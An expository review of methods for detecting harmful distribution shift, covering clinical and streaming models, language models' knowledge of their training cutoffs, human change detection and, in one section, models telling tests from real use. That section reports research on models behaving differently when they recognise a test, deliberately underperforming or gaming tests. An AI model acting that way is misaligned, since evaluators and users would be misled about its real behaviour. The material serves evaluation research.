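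Nguyen and colleagues provide the evidence on harmless change that the Detectron tests lacked. They used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. In the first test, they trained a model on earlier admissions and applied it to later half-years up to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, in line with an intended false alarm rate of 5%. In the second, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best competing methods. The two tests suggest that D3M can tell some harmful shifts from harmless ones, but they cover only one harmless shift, and the change in age was extreme.

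The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, which excludes concept drift. Under this assumption, if a model becomes worse on new data, some rule must fit the old data well and disagree with the model more often on the new data, because the correct rule does exactly that. But such a rule can also exist when the model hasn't become worse, because the old data don't determine every answer and the model may have guessed the remaining ones correctly.

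Nguyen and colleagues argue that disagreement implies harm if it rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the shift can change the probability of any set of inputs and ε limits the error rate on old data. But the inputs on which two classifiers disagree form such a set, so their disagreement rate can't rise by more than κ. No actual shift can meet the condition, so the argument doesn't connect disagreement to harm. The guarantee against false alarms has a similar gap, because it covers only shifts that don't increase disagreement, and some harmless shifts do. This guarantee also applies to an idealised version of D3M with two classes. For that version, Nguyen and colleagues show that detection can fail at any batch size if the alternative classifiers can disagree as much on familiar data as on new data, which is more likely when the original model is poor.

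### Correcting guessed labels with a few real ones

A few real labels make most of these assumptions unnecessary. In *prediction-powered risk monitoring* (PPRM), a second model guesses the labels of many new cases, and a small labelled sample shows how wrong the resulting error estimate is. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate as

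average guessed error on unlabelled cases + average of (true error − guessed error) on labelled cases

Suppose the hospital's model has an estimated error rate of 6% on 10,000 unlabelled X-rays, based on guessed labels. Doctors then label a random sample of 400. The guessed labels give 24 errors in this sample, also 6%, but the doctors' labels give 44, or 11%. The estimate was 5 points too low in the sample, so adding 5 points to the 6% for all 10,000 X-rays gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

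The margin of error depends on how often the guesses are wrong about individual X-rays. If the guesses missed 22 errors among the 400 labeled X-rays and counted 2 that weren't there, the correction has a standard error of about 1.20 points. The 6% estimate has a standard error of 0.24 points because it comes from 10,000 cases. Combining the two gives an estimate of 11%, with a standard error of 1.22 points and a 95% interval from 8.6% to 13.4%. The 400 labels alone would give the same estimate, but with an interval from 7.9% to 14.1%. If the old error rate was 6% and the tolerance is 2 points, only the first interval lies entirely above the 8% limit.

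These intervals use the bell curve as an approximation. A guarantee that uses only the range of possible values needs much wider margins. With 400 labels, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a one-sided 95% margin of 6.1 points for the error rate. The margin for the correction is twice as large, because each difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so by this measure the guesses would make the estimate worse. PPRM instead monitors the stream with a bound that narrows when the estimates vary little and stays valid however often the hospital checks it. It also uses past data to adjust the weight given to the guesses. If the guesses are unrelated to the true errors, their weight should fall towards zero, so that the estimate relies mainly on the real labels.

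The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds the upper bound on the old error plus the tolerance. Because the average covers the whole period since deployment, a late change takes longer to detect than an early one. If the model's error rate is 6% for the first 1,000 patients and 11% after that, the average reaches 8% only after another 667 patients, even without sampling uncertainty.

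Zhang and colleagues tested PPRM on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the images. Each step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The true error passed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. In another test, a language model received harder questions from step 200 onwards. Its error passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only labels did so at about step 530. More accurate guesses shortened the delay. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, supplied the guesses, the alarm came at about step 450.

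PPRM improves only modestly on using labels alone, and most of its benefit comes from having some real labels. With them, it can detect concept drift even when the inputs and the guesses stay the same. Its guarantee holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current patients. If doctors order a confirming test only for difficult X-rays, the correction will be too large or too small for the rest.

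### Separating changes in patients from faults in the data

A change in the inputs may also come from the software that records them. Suppose the link to a hospital's laboratory fails for half the patients, and the system replaces their missing blood values with the average. The records now resemble those of a healthier population, although the patients are as ill as before. Reweighting would emphasize old cases in which the blood values really were average, and the outcomes of those cases are a poor guide to the outcomes of patients with missing values.

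Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrate the problem using a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will stop subscribing. In one scenario, users listen less and more of them leave. In another, the software fails to match some users to their listening history, so it records zero activity for them even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

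| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old record's label. This assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. Optimal transport and the method it was compared with were each accurate only when their own assumptions held. When both kinds of change occurred, assuming no change was more accurate than using either method.

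*Counterfactual model testing* recreates both changes on old data with known labels. Staff can use the hospital's logs to find which blood values are missing, delete the same share from the old records, and fill in the average, as the live system does. They then reweight the old cases to match the current patients, using only features that the fault didn't affect, such as age. They run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. To estimate how much a repair would help, they repeat the test with the reweighting but without the deletions.

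The method assumes that the unaffected features capture the relevant change in the population, and that their relation to everything else has stayed the same. It also requires logs detailed enough to reproduce each fault. Leest and colleagues tested it on real datasets with simulated faults, such as missing values, outdated records and changed units. On twelve public datasets with missing values, the estimated F1 score was off by 2.6 points out of 100 on average, compared with 4.0 for reweighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On a set of loan records with the same kind of fault, assuming no change was slightly more accurate. These tests assumed that staff had identified every fault. The errors were larger when four faults occurred together and staff had identified only some of them.

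In a simulated twelve-week deployment of the subscription model, the size of a fault poorly predicted the harm it did. In week 6, the software failed to retrieve many user profiles, but repairing this would have improved the F1 score very little. In week 9, correcting the units of the payment data was the most valuable repair, but in a test that did not account for the change in the population, it wrongly appeared to make the model slightly worse.

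The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of users who left. Leest and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. If users with the same recorded features had become more likely to leave, that would be concept drift, which neither reweighting nor recreating data faults can reproduce. The labels that showed the drop became available only after 37 days.

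## Whether language models recognise outdated knowledge and unfamiliar settings

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its knowledge of the world comes mainly from the text it was trained on. Its **training cutoff** is the latest date represented in that text. When a fact changes after the cutoff, the model faces concept drift, because the question stays the same while the right answer changes. For example, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The model relied on higher American limits, although the European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, and its answer did not mention that the information might be old.

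Unlike the hospital's image classifier, a language model can answer questions about time. A user can ask it the year or tell it today's date, and in principle it could then work out that some of its knowledge is outdated.

### The implied year and the stated year

The verb tenses a language model predicts can imply a current year even when the model doesn't name one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had models continue the words "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on. For each year, they compared the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The implied current year is the first one for which the present and future verbs have the higher total.

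They tested 13 *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. On average, the implied year was about ten months from the training cutoff. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.7 years. Simply guessing 2023 for every model would be off by about 14 months, because eight of the models have cutoffs in 2023 and the other five in September 2020, so ten months is only a modest improvement. But the implied year did separate the two groups. It was 2019 or 2020 for every model with a 2020 cutoff and between 2021 and 2024 for those with a 2023 cutoff.

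The implied year seems to come from simple patterns in the training text. The OLMo2 family of open models is trained on two collections of text in turn. Training on the second moved the implied year from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. Counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in samples of the two collections gave implied years of 2020 and 2024. The researchers found a single direction in the larger model's activations that carries this information. When they replaced its value with the one from another year, the verb tense changed to match.

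The year a model states when asked has a different origin. Before *fine-tuning* (further training on example requests with good answers), the smaller OLMo2 model's answers to ten versions of the question had a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, the model answered 2223.

They then tried to change both years with a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's text. They told a small OLMo2 model, which they had fine-tuned with such prompts, that the current year was 1900, then 1901, and so on up to 2250. The model stated the year in the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its implied year matched in only 1.7% and always fell within 2019–2030. Results for other models varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year in the prompt, but its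 implied year matched 1.1% of the time. For the largest Qwen3.5 model tested, the implied year matched 53.3% of the time.

No method moved the implied year and the stated year together. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the weights that link years to verb tenses. This brought the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight trials, but the edited models still stated 2022 or 2023.

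A model that has been told today's date can therefore repeat it correctly and still write as if it were an earlier year. With a cutoff in December 2023 and a prompt saying that it is October 2026, it might answer "2026" when asked for the year and continue "In 2025 there" with "will". These experiments measure only the choice of tense, so it is unclear how much the implied year affects other answers. The date also lets the model calculate how much time has passed since its cutoff, if it has the cutoff right, but adds no facts about that period.

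### What models report about their own cutoffs

Many models get their own cutoff wrong. Pęzik and colleagues estimated the true cutoffs by asking 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and scoring each answer from 0 to 2. They ordered the scores by event date and looked for change points. Their algorithm works on a complete record, unlike CUSUM, and divides it into segments so that the scores within each are as similar as possible, with a penalty for every additional division.

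xAI's Grok 4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024, and its scores then declined, which fits the cutoff that xAI declares. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, its answer was a date in late 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, while OpenAI gives July 2024 and the model's scores dropped in September 2023. These errors may occur because much of the web text about cutoffs describes earlier models. A model that relies on its own stated cutoff would misjudge how old its knowledge is, even with the correct current date in its prompt.

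A single cutoff date can also hide a gradual decline in knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 on questions about February 2023 onward, and to 0.05 on questions about December 2024 onward. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop, but the model also did less well on questions about the preceding two years.

Each model was instructed to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, so refusals work as a crude detector of unknown events. For questions about events after a model's last change point, refusal rates ranged from 13% for the small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from Google. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of these late questions, but also 29% of those about events before February 2023, many of which were probably in its training text. Grok 4 refused fewer of the late questions, 77%, but only 6.5% of those about events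 before its first change point.

A refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Many of the questions contain a date, and fine-tuning can teach a model to decline any question about events after a certain day. Pęzik and colleagues point out that such a model may refuse even when its training text covers the event.

### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, claim that a model's activations contain a more direct signal of whether a fact has changed since training. They wrote 3,511 questions about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company in a given year, and took the correct answers from Wikidata, a public database. They tested six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024 on these questions.

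As a model begins its answer, its activations at one layer form a vector h. A *linear probe* turns this vector into a score,

σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b to separate questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff from those whose answers hadn't. On facts held out of the probe's training, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. The average AUROC of other methods, including the uncertainty of the model's next word and the consistency of repeated answers, was between 0.49 and 0.57.

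An answer can have changed since the cutoff only if the question concerns a later year, so a probe could do well just by reading the year in the question. Elbadry and colleagues therefore restricted the test to questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. The year probably remains a partial clue, because more posts change hands as time passes. For a model from 2022, the answer to a question about 2026 is more likely to have changed than the answer to one about 2023.

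They attribute the failure of uncertainty measures to geometry. The probe's direction w is nearly at right angles to the corresponding directions for correctness and uncertainty, and removing those two directions from the activations hardly affected the probe. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always nearly at right angles, and removing two random directions made about as little difference.

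A simpler explanation is that the models didn't know most of the answers. Among questions where the fact hadn't changed, Llama 2 answered 279 correctly and gave wrong names for 1,611. Uncertainty shows that the model lacks an answer, which can happen whether or not someone new holds the post. It does carry some information about the model's recall, because on average the models were least uncertain about correct answers to unchanged facts, more uncertain about outdated answers and most uncertain about invented ones.

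The more basic problem is that a model's weights can't contain information about an event that nobody had predicted when its training text was written. If two clubs looked alike at the cutoff and one later sacked its coach, nothing inside the model could show which one did. The best possible AUROC for such pairs is 0.5, for the same reason that unchanged inputs can't reveal concept drift.

The probe must therefore be detecting how likely a change was. A model can learn that coaches rarely stay long and that owners often do. Its training data may also have mentioned that a change was coming. For example, Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, and by then the press had reported that Pennsylvania governor Tom Wolf could not run again and would leave office in January 2023.

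Such clues could account for much of the reported performance. Suppose half of the questions are about coaches and half about company owners, and that 80% of the coaching posts but only 10% of the companies have changed hands since the cutoff. A score based only on whether the question is about a coach or an owner would then have an AUROC of 0.85. The researchers' comparison includes no baseline that uses only the wording of the question, so it doesn't show how much the activations add.

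#### The paired-cutoff experiment

Elbadry and colleagues address this objection by giving identical questions to two models with different training cutoffs. They chose posts whose holder changed after the earlier model's cutoff but before the later model's. Across 12 pairs of models, the probability that the earlier model's probe gave the higher score was between 0.975 and 0.998.

This rules out both probes responding in the same way to some property of the question, such as an obscure club or a post with high turnover. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Suppose a club changed its coach in March 2023. The labels mark this as a change for Llama 2 but not for Mistral 7B, whose cutoff is September 2023. Two classifiers given only the words of the questions could learn to disagree in the same way, for instance by treating 2023 as a late year for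 one model and an early year for the other.

The test questions also seem to overlap with the training questions. The largest comparison uses 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of the data would contain only about 700. Some of the near-perfect separation may therefore come from questions whose labels the probes had already learned.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the models represent outdatedness itself. The researchers averaged the difference between activations for outdated and correct answers, then added the resulting direction to the activations as the model answered. This lowered the scores of both the outdated name and invented names, so they concluded that the direction represents competition between possible office-holders, not outdatedness specifically. Removing the direction changed none of the 300 Llama 2 answers they checked.

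A separate probe distinguished outdated answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This finding is easier to accept because the model does not need information about later events. The signal only has to reflect whether the model recalled a real former office-holder or invented a name.

Even if the drift probe estimates only how likely a fact is to have changed, it could help decide when to search the web. It would work like a medicine's expiry date, which is based on how long such products usually last, not on an inspection of the bottle.

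### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have also found internal signals for whether a model has information about a particular person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked models about athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features were active mainly for names the model knew, and others mainly for names it didn't.

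These features affect how the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the features for unknown names, the model refused questions about people it otherwise recognised. Strengthening the features for known names made it invent facts about people who were not in its training data. The researchers found the features in base models, but the same features also influenced refusals in versions fine-tuned for conversation, so fine-tuning seems to use a signal already present in the base model.

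Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because his name activates the features that suppress the refusal. It refuses to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

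The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. It had apparently learned enough about Karpathy to suppress the refusal but not enough to answer correctly, so it produced a plausible answer instead.

A signal of this kind would probably not help with facts that have changed. When Llama 2 named a former coach of Paris Saint-Germain as the coach in 2026, both the club and the old answer were familiar. Recognising a name shows only that the model has information about it, which may be out of date. A person or word that first appears after the training cutoff is a better test of whether a model can notice something new.

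### Words coined after the cutoff

New words give researchers material that a model can't have seen in training, provided the words are dated correctly. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and expressions and searched for the earliest use of each. They tested 21 models, with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026, on words from before and after each model's cutoff. The table shows the average accuracy.

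| Task | Proprietary models, before cutoff | After cutoff | Open models, before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it from one sentence of use | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose it to fill a gap in a sentence | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

Models still get some later words right, partly because some are easy to work out. A reader new to the Korean compound for "heat-wave pauper" can guess its meaning from the parts. This is much harder with abbreviations that keep only one syllable of each original word. Some dates may also be too late, since a word can circulate before its earliest recorded use. A few of the later samples are also small. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had only 82 words from after its cutoff.

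Models were also weak on words from just before their cutoffs. In a closer comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Recent words had appeared in fewer documents, so the models had less to learn from. A model's cutoff date is therefore a poor guide to what it learned about the final months before that date.

These results measure how well models perform despite novelty, not whether they detect it. The instructions allowed "don't know" as an answer, but Kim and colleagues scored it as wrong. A model that answered "don't know" for every new word would get the same score as one that confidently made up a definition for each. The scores therefore leave out the difference that matters most to a hospital that wants to know when to distrust an answer.

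On 53 words from after its training cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 23% from the word alone, 42% with an example sentence and 70% with web search. The gain from a single sentence shows that a model can often use a new word without having learned it in advance. A system that could detect which words it didn't know could seek help only for those, instead of searching for every word or risking a guess.

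### Telling tests from real use

A model's setting can also be unfamiliar. Researchers test models on exam questions and staged tasks before release, and afterwards people use them for real work. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to distinguish testing from real use. It resembles the classifier test for old and new data, except that the language model is the classifier and nobody has trained it on labelled examples of testing and real use.

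In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, including standard benchmarks and real conversations, and asked models which ones came from tests. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of *agents*, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. The best AUROC for a model on those transcripts was 0.95.

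In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the interaction seems to have emerged naturally. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that point to a test. The same questions don't suit every model, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination for each model from a list of 20.

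Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three proprietary families, the newest model did best. The human baseline of 0.92 comes from different transcripts, so comparing it with these scores doesn't show how close models are to human performance. The reported scores may also be slightly too high, because they cover the full collection, including the transcripts used to choose the questions.

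#### The writer's style as a false clue

A judge model could separate test transcripts from real ones without recognising anything about tests. Suppose one model wrote the responses in all the test transcripts and half of the real ones, and a second model wrote the responses in the rest. If the judge only rates the second model's style as more natural, its AUROC is 0.75.

Li and colleagues had six models rate how closely transcripts written by each of the six resembled real use, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing of judge and writer. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, although it should have made no difference because all the transcripts came from real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and judges showed little sign of favouring their own model family.

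An earlier proposal was to replace the last response in a real conversation with one from the model under test. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine final messages, but the writer's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation. They recommend using real conversations from the judge's own model family. When these aren't available, they adjust the scores slightly to reduce differences between writers. In their checks, this brought the AUROC closer to the value measured on transcripts from a single family.

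The mix of tasks is another possible clue. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, many of them short questions and answers, compared with 56% of the real ones. A judge that labelled every chat as a test and every agent task as real use would have an AUROC of 0.60. This is well below the measured values, so the models must also use other information. Some of it may be obvious, such as the exam format of a multiple-choice question with four lettered options.

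### Why awareness matters for test results

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, evaluators will misjudge how it behaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, which requires an AUROC of only 0.88 if its scores for tests and for real tasks follow bell curves of equal width. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, while users will see it in 8% of real tasks.

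Li and colleagues note that a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may behave badly in a simulation when it detects that its actions have no consequences. In tests of ability, a model may deliberately underperform, or use its knowledge of the test to score higher than it should. The direction of the error depends on how the model uses what it has recognised, and the AUROC doesn't measure this.

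A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Li and colleagues measure only the ability, but they cite evidence that some models mention being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs in one set of experiments. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were unaware, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

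Other experiments have found that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Researchers located directions in the activations of several models that represent whether the setting is a test. Strengthening or removing these directions changed how the models behaved in safety tests. This effect on behaviour is stronger evidence of a problem than a high AUROC alone.

Whether a model's recognition of a test casts doubt on the result depends partly on the test. A model that solves a difficult mathematics problem without cheating has shown that it can solve it, even if it recognised the problem as a test. Good behaviour in a staged chance to steal data is much less informative if the model could tell that the situation was staged. Li and colleagues therefore also report how easily models recognise each benchmark, so that evaluators can give less weight to good behaviour in the most recognisable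 tests.

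## How people detect novelty and change

People, too, may recognise something as new when asked about it but fail to notice it unprompted. Psychologists have studied these two abilities with different experiments. They have also measured how much people revise their expectations after a surprise, an amount that should depend on what caused the surprise.

### The orienting response and recognition memory

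When a dog hears an unfamiliar sound, it pricks up its ears and turns its head. In a person, the heart briefly slows, the pupils widen and the skin conducts electricity slightly better. This reaction is called the **orienting response**. If the sound keeps repeating without consequence, the response fades, a process called **habituation**.

The Soviet physiologist Evgeny Sokolov, who studied the response in the 1950s, concluded that the brain builds a model of a repeated stimulus and reacts when an input doesn't match it. After people had habituated to a tone, the response returned when he made the tone quieter. If the response had faded because nerve cells were tired, a quieter tone should have produced an even weaker response.

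Recognition-memory experiments test directly whether people can tell new things from old ones. In one that the psychologist Lionel Standing published in 1973, people viewed 10,000 pictures over five days. They were then shown pairs of one old and one new picture, and chose the old one correctly about 83% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83. A picture counted as new if it wasn't in the series, so a photograph of a dog could be new to someone who had seen thousands of dogs.

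### Tracking a quantity that sometimes jumps

Noticing a change is useful mainly if people then revise what they expect. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented share price. It varies around $10 with a standard deviation of $1, until a court case ends well and the average jumps to $20. A trader predicts the next price with a simple rule:

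new prediction = old prediction + α · (latest price − old prediction)

The *learning rate* α is the share of the error that the trader corrects. No fixed rate works well both before and after the jump. With α = 0.2, the prediction is still about $3.30 too low, on average, after five days at the new level. With α = 0.8, it is only about 40 cents too low after two days, but the trader also reacts more to random fluctuations. While the average is stable, the predictions vary with a standard deviation of about 82 cents at the higher rate, compared with 33 cents at the lower one.

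*An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating* (Nassar, Wilson and colleagues, 2010) used a **predictive-inference task** to study how people handle this problem, and many researchers have since adapted the task. *Consistency within change* (Loosen, Seow and Hauser, 2024) used a version in which a particle flies from the centre of a circle to its edge, and the player tries to catch it by placing a bucket there. The landing places scatter around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 12 degrees. On each trial, the mean has a one in eight chance of jumping to a random place on the circle. If a particle lands 40 degrees from the centre of the bucket and the player then moves the bucket 30 degrees towards the landing place, the learning rate on that trial is 0.75.

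A widely used model of the task, set out in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, calculates the learning rate as

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here Ω is the *change-point probability*, the probability that the mean has just jumped, and τ is the *relative uncertainty*. If the mean has jumped, the earlier landings are irrelevant, so the learning rate should be 1, which moves the bucket all the way to the new landing place. If it hasn't, the learning rate should be τ. The rule averages these two learning rates, weighted by the probability of each case. With τ = 0.1, a change-point probability of 0.05 gives a learning rate of about 0.15, and one of 0.9 gives 0.91.

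Relative uncertainty is the fraction of the player's uncertainty about the next landing that comes from not knowing the mean, as opposed to random scatter. After n landings around the same mean, it is about 1/(n + 1), so it is one half after one landing and 0.1 after nine. This makes the prediction an average of all the landings since the last jump.

The change-point probability comes from Bayes' rule:

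Ω = H·U / [H·U + (1 − H)·N]

H is the chance of a jump on any trial, U is the probability density of the landing place if the mean has jumped, and N is its density if the mean has stayed the same. In the circle task, H is 1/8 and U is 1/360 per degree. With τ = 0.1, a 10-degree miss gives a change-point probability of about 2%, a 30-degree miss gives 17%, and a 50-degree miss gives 97%. The model is similar to but simpler than the Bayesian algorithm of Adams and MacKay, because it keeps a single running estimate instead of one for every possible run length.

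### How closely people follow the rule

Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, asked 96 people to track a hidden person throwing snowballs. A snowball landed every 1.5 seconds, the thrower occasionally moved, and participants continuously adjusted a slider to show where they thought the thrower was. In a second task, they estimated the share of blue on a hidden wheel from a series of blue and yellow circles, knowing that the wheel might change. The correlation between their estimates and those of an optimal Bayesian learner averaged 0.96 for the thrower's position and 0.80 for the share of blue.

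These correlations don't prove that people adjusted their learning rates, because a well-chosen fixed rate would also produce estimates that rise and fall with the optimal ones. The measured learning rates are better evidence. In the snowball task, the average rate jumped to nearly 1 at the first landing after a move and then fell. In the colour task it rose more smoothly, and it was still above its previous level at the eighth circle after a change. A single blue circle is weak evidence of a new wheel, so people had to stay responsive for longer. In both tasks, the optimal learner's rates followed almost the same course as people's.

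Foucault and Meyniel claim only that people's behaviour has the same properties as the Bayesian calculation, not that people perform it. They had told participants that sudden changes would happen, so the results show how well people respond to a kind of change they expect.

Individual differences in learning rate are only partly stable. Loosen and colleagues tested 219 people twice, about 81 days apart, and compared the two sessions with an intraclass correlation (1 means perfect agreement). The correlation was at least 0.545, which they classify as moderate, for learning rates on the trials before and after a jump, but only 0.156 for the trial of the jump itself. On that trial, nearly everyone moved the bucket almost all the way to the new landing place, so the small differences between people were mostly noise.

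This is a problem for psychiatric research, which often uses the task. One study, for example, reported that patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder give too much weight to new information. Learning rates at the jump itself hardly distinguish between people, so they are a poor measure for comparing patients. The fall in the learning rate from the jump to the following trials is a better measure, with a correlation of 0.64.

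The evidence is also weaker for the second part of the rule than for the first. In both sessions, people clearly learned more when the change-point probability was high, but relative uncertainty had no clear effect in the first session and a small one in the second. It mattered more in Foucault and Meyniel's colour task, where a single observation seldom reveals a change and uncertainty should drive most of the adjustment.

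### Change points and oddballs

A surprising observation doesn't always call for more learning. Someone whose commute takes an hour longer than usual should expect more delays if roadworks have begun, but not if a lorry has overturned. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank built a video game around this distinction for *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (2019). Players placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon at its centre. In some blocks of trials, the cannon kept the same aim until it suddenly turned to a random new direction (a *change point*). In others, its aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a ball flew in a random direction unrelated to the aim (an *oddball*).

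A ball that lands far from the shield can be equally surprising in both conditions. After a change point, the player should follow the rule above. An oddball carries no information about the cannon's aim, so the learning rate should be

α = (1 − Ω)τ

where Ω is now the probability that the ball was an oddball. If τ is 0.1 and Ω is 0.9, the player should correct 91% of the error in the first condition and 1% in the second.

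Players adjusted in the right directions, though to varying degrees. Surprise increased their learning in change-point blocks and decreased it in oddball blocks. It had no clear effect on average across the two, so researchers who mixed them together might have concluded that surprise is irrelevant to learning.

Scalp electrodes recorded the *P300*, a positive voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after an event. It was larger after both change points and oddballs. A larger P300 went with more learning in change-point blocks but less learning in oddball blocks. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports the same reversal for brain and pupil signals, as predicted before data collection. These signals seem to register surprising events, while some other process determines whether those events matter for the future.

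The game made that second judgement fairly easy, because players first practised with a visible cannon and the two kinds of surprise came in separate blocks. Someone who doesn't know which kind to expect can't tell from one stray ball whether the cannon has turned, and has to see where the next ones land.

### Weaker responses to gradual change

In *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked 109 students to predict numbers between 0 and 50. In one block, the average jumped directly from 25 to 35. In another, it rose from 25 to 30 and then to 35, and the researchers arranged the numbers so that none stood out from the one before. Students had higher learning rates after abrupt changes than during gradual ones.

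The rule for change points prescribes a low learning rate after a small error, since small errors are usually noise. Under gradual change, however, the errors tend to be in the same direction. If the average rises by 0.5 per trial and the learning rate is 0.2, the predictions settle about 2.5 below the true average. The numbers in this experiment had a standard deviation of 1.7, so a gap of that size would seldom look surprising, and the person would keep lagging behind.

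Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the emotion of surprise, which only a large error triggers. To measure surprise, they showed a letter on a green rectangle and timed how quickly students pressed the matching mouse button. The rectangle was as wide as the student's latest error, and the researchers treated slower responses as a sign of surprise. But the test doesn't isolate surprise, because an unusually wide rectangle might slow people down by distracting them.

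Another explanation is that investors and others have limited attention and focus it on dramatic events. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that counts against this. People played a game in which a subsidy changed, and they responded to the changes about equally whether or not they had to do another task at the same time.

A third explanation is that people judge each new case against the previous one. In an experiment on dishonesty, some participants repeatedly estimated the number of coins in a jar and earned more for higher estimates, while others decided whether to approve the estimates. The approvers accepted inflated estimates more readily when the inflation grew gradually. Their standard had moved with the estimates, as a sliding reference window moves with a stream of data.

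### System neglect

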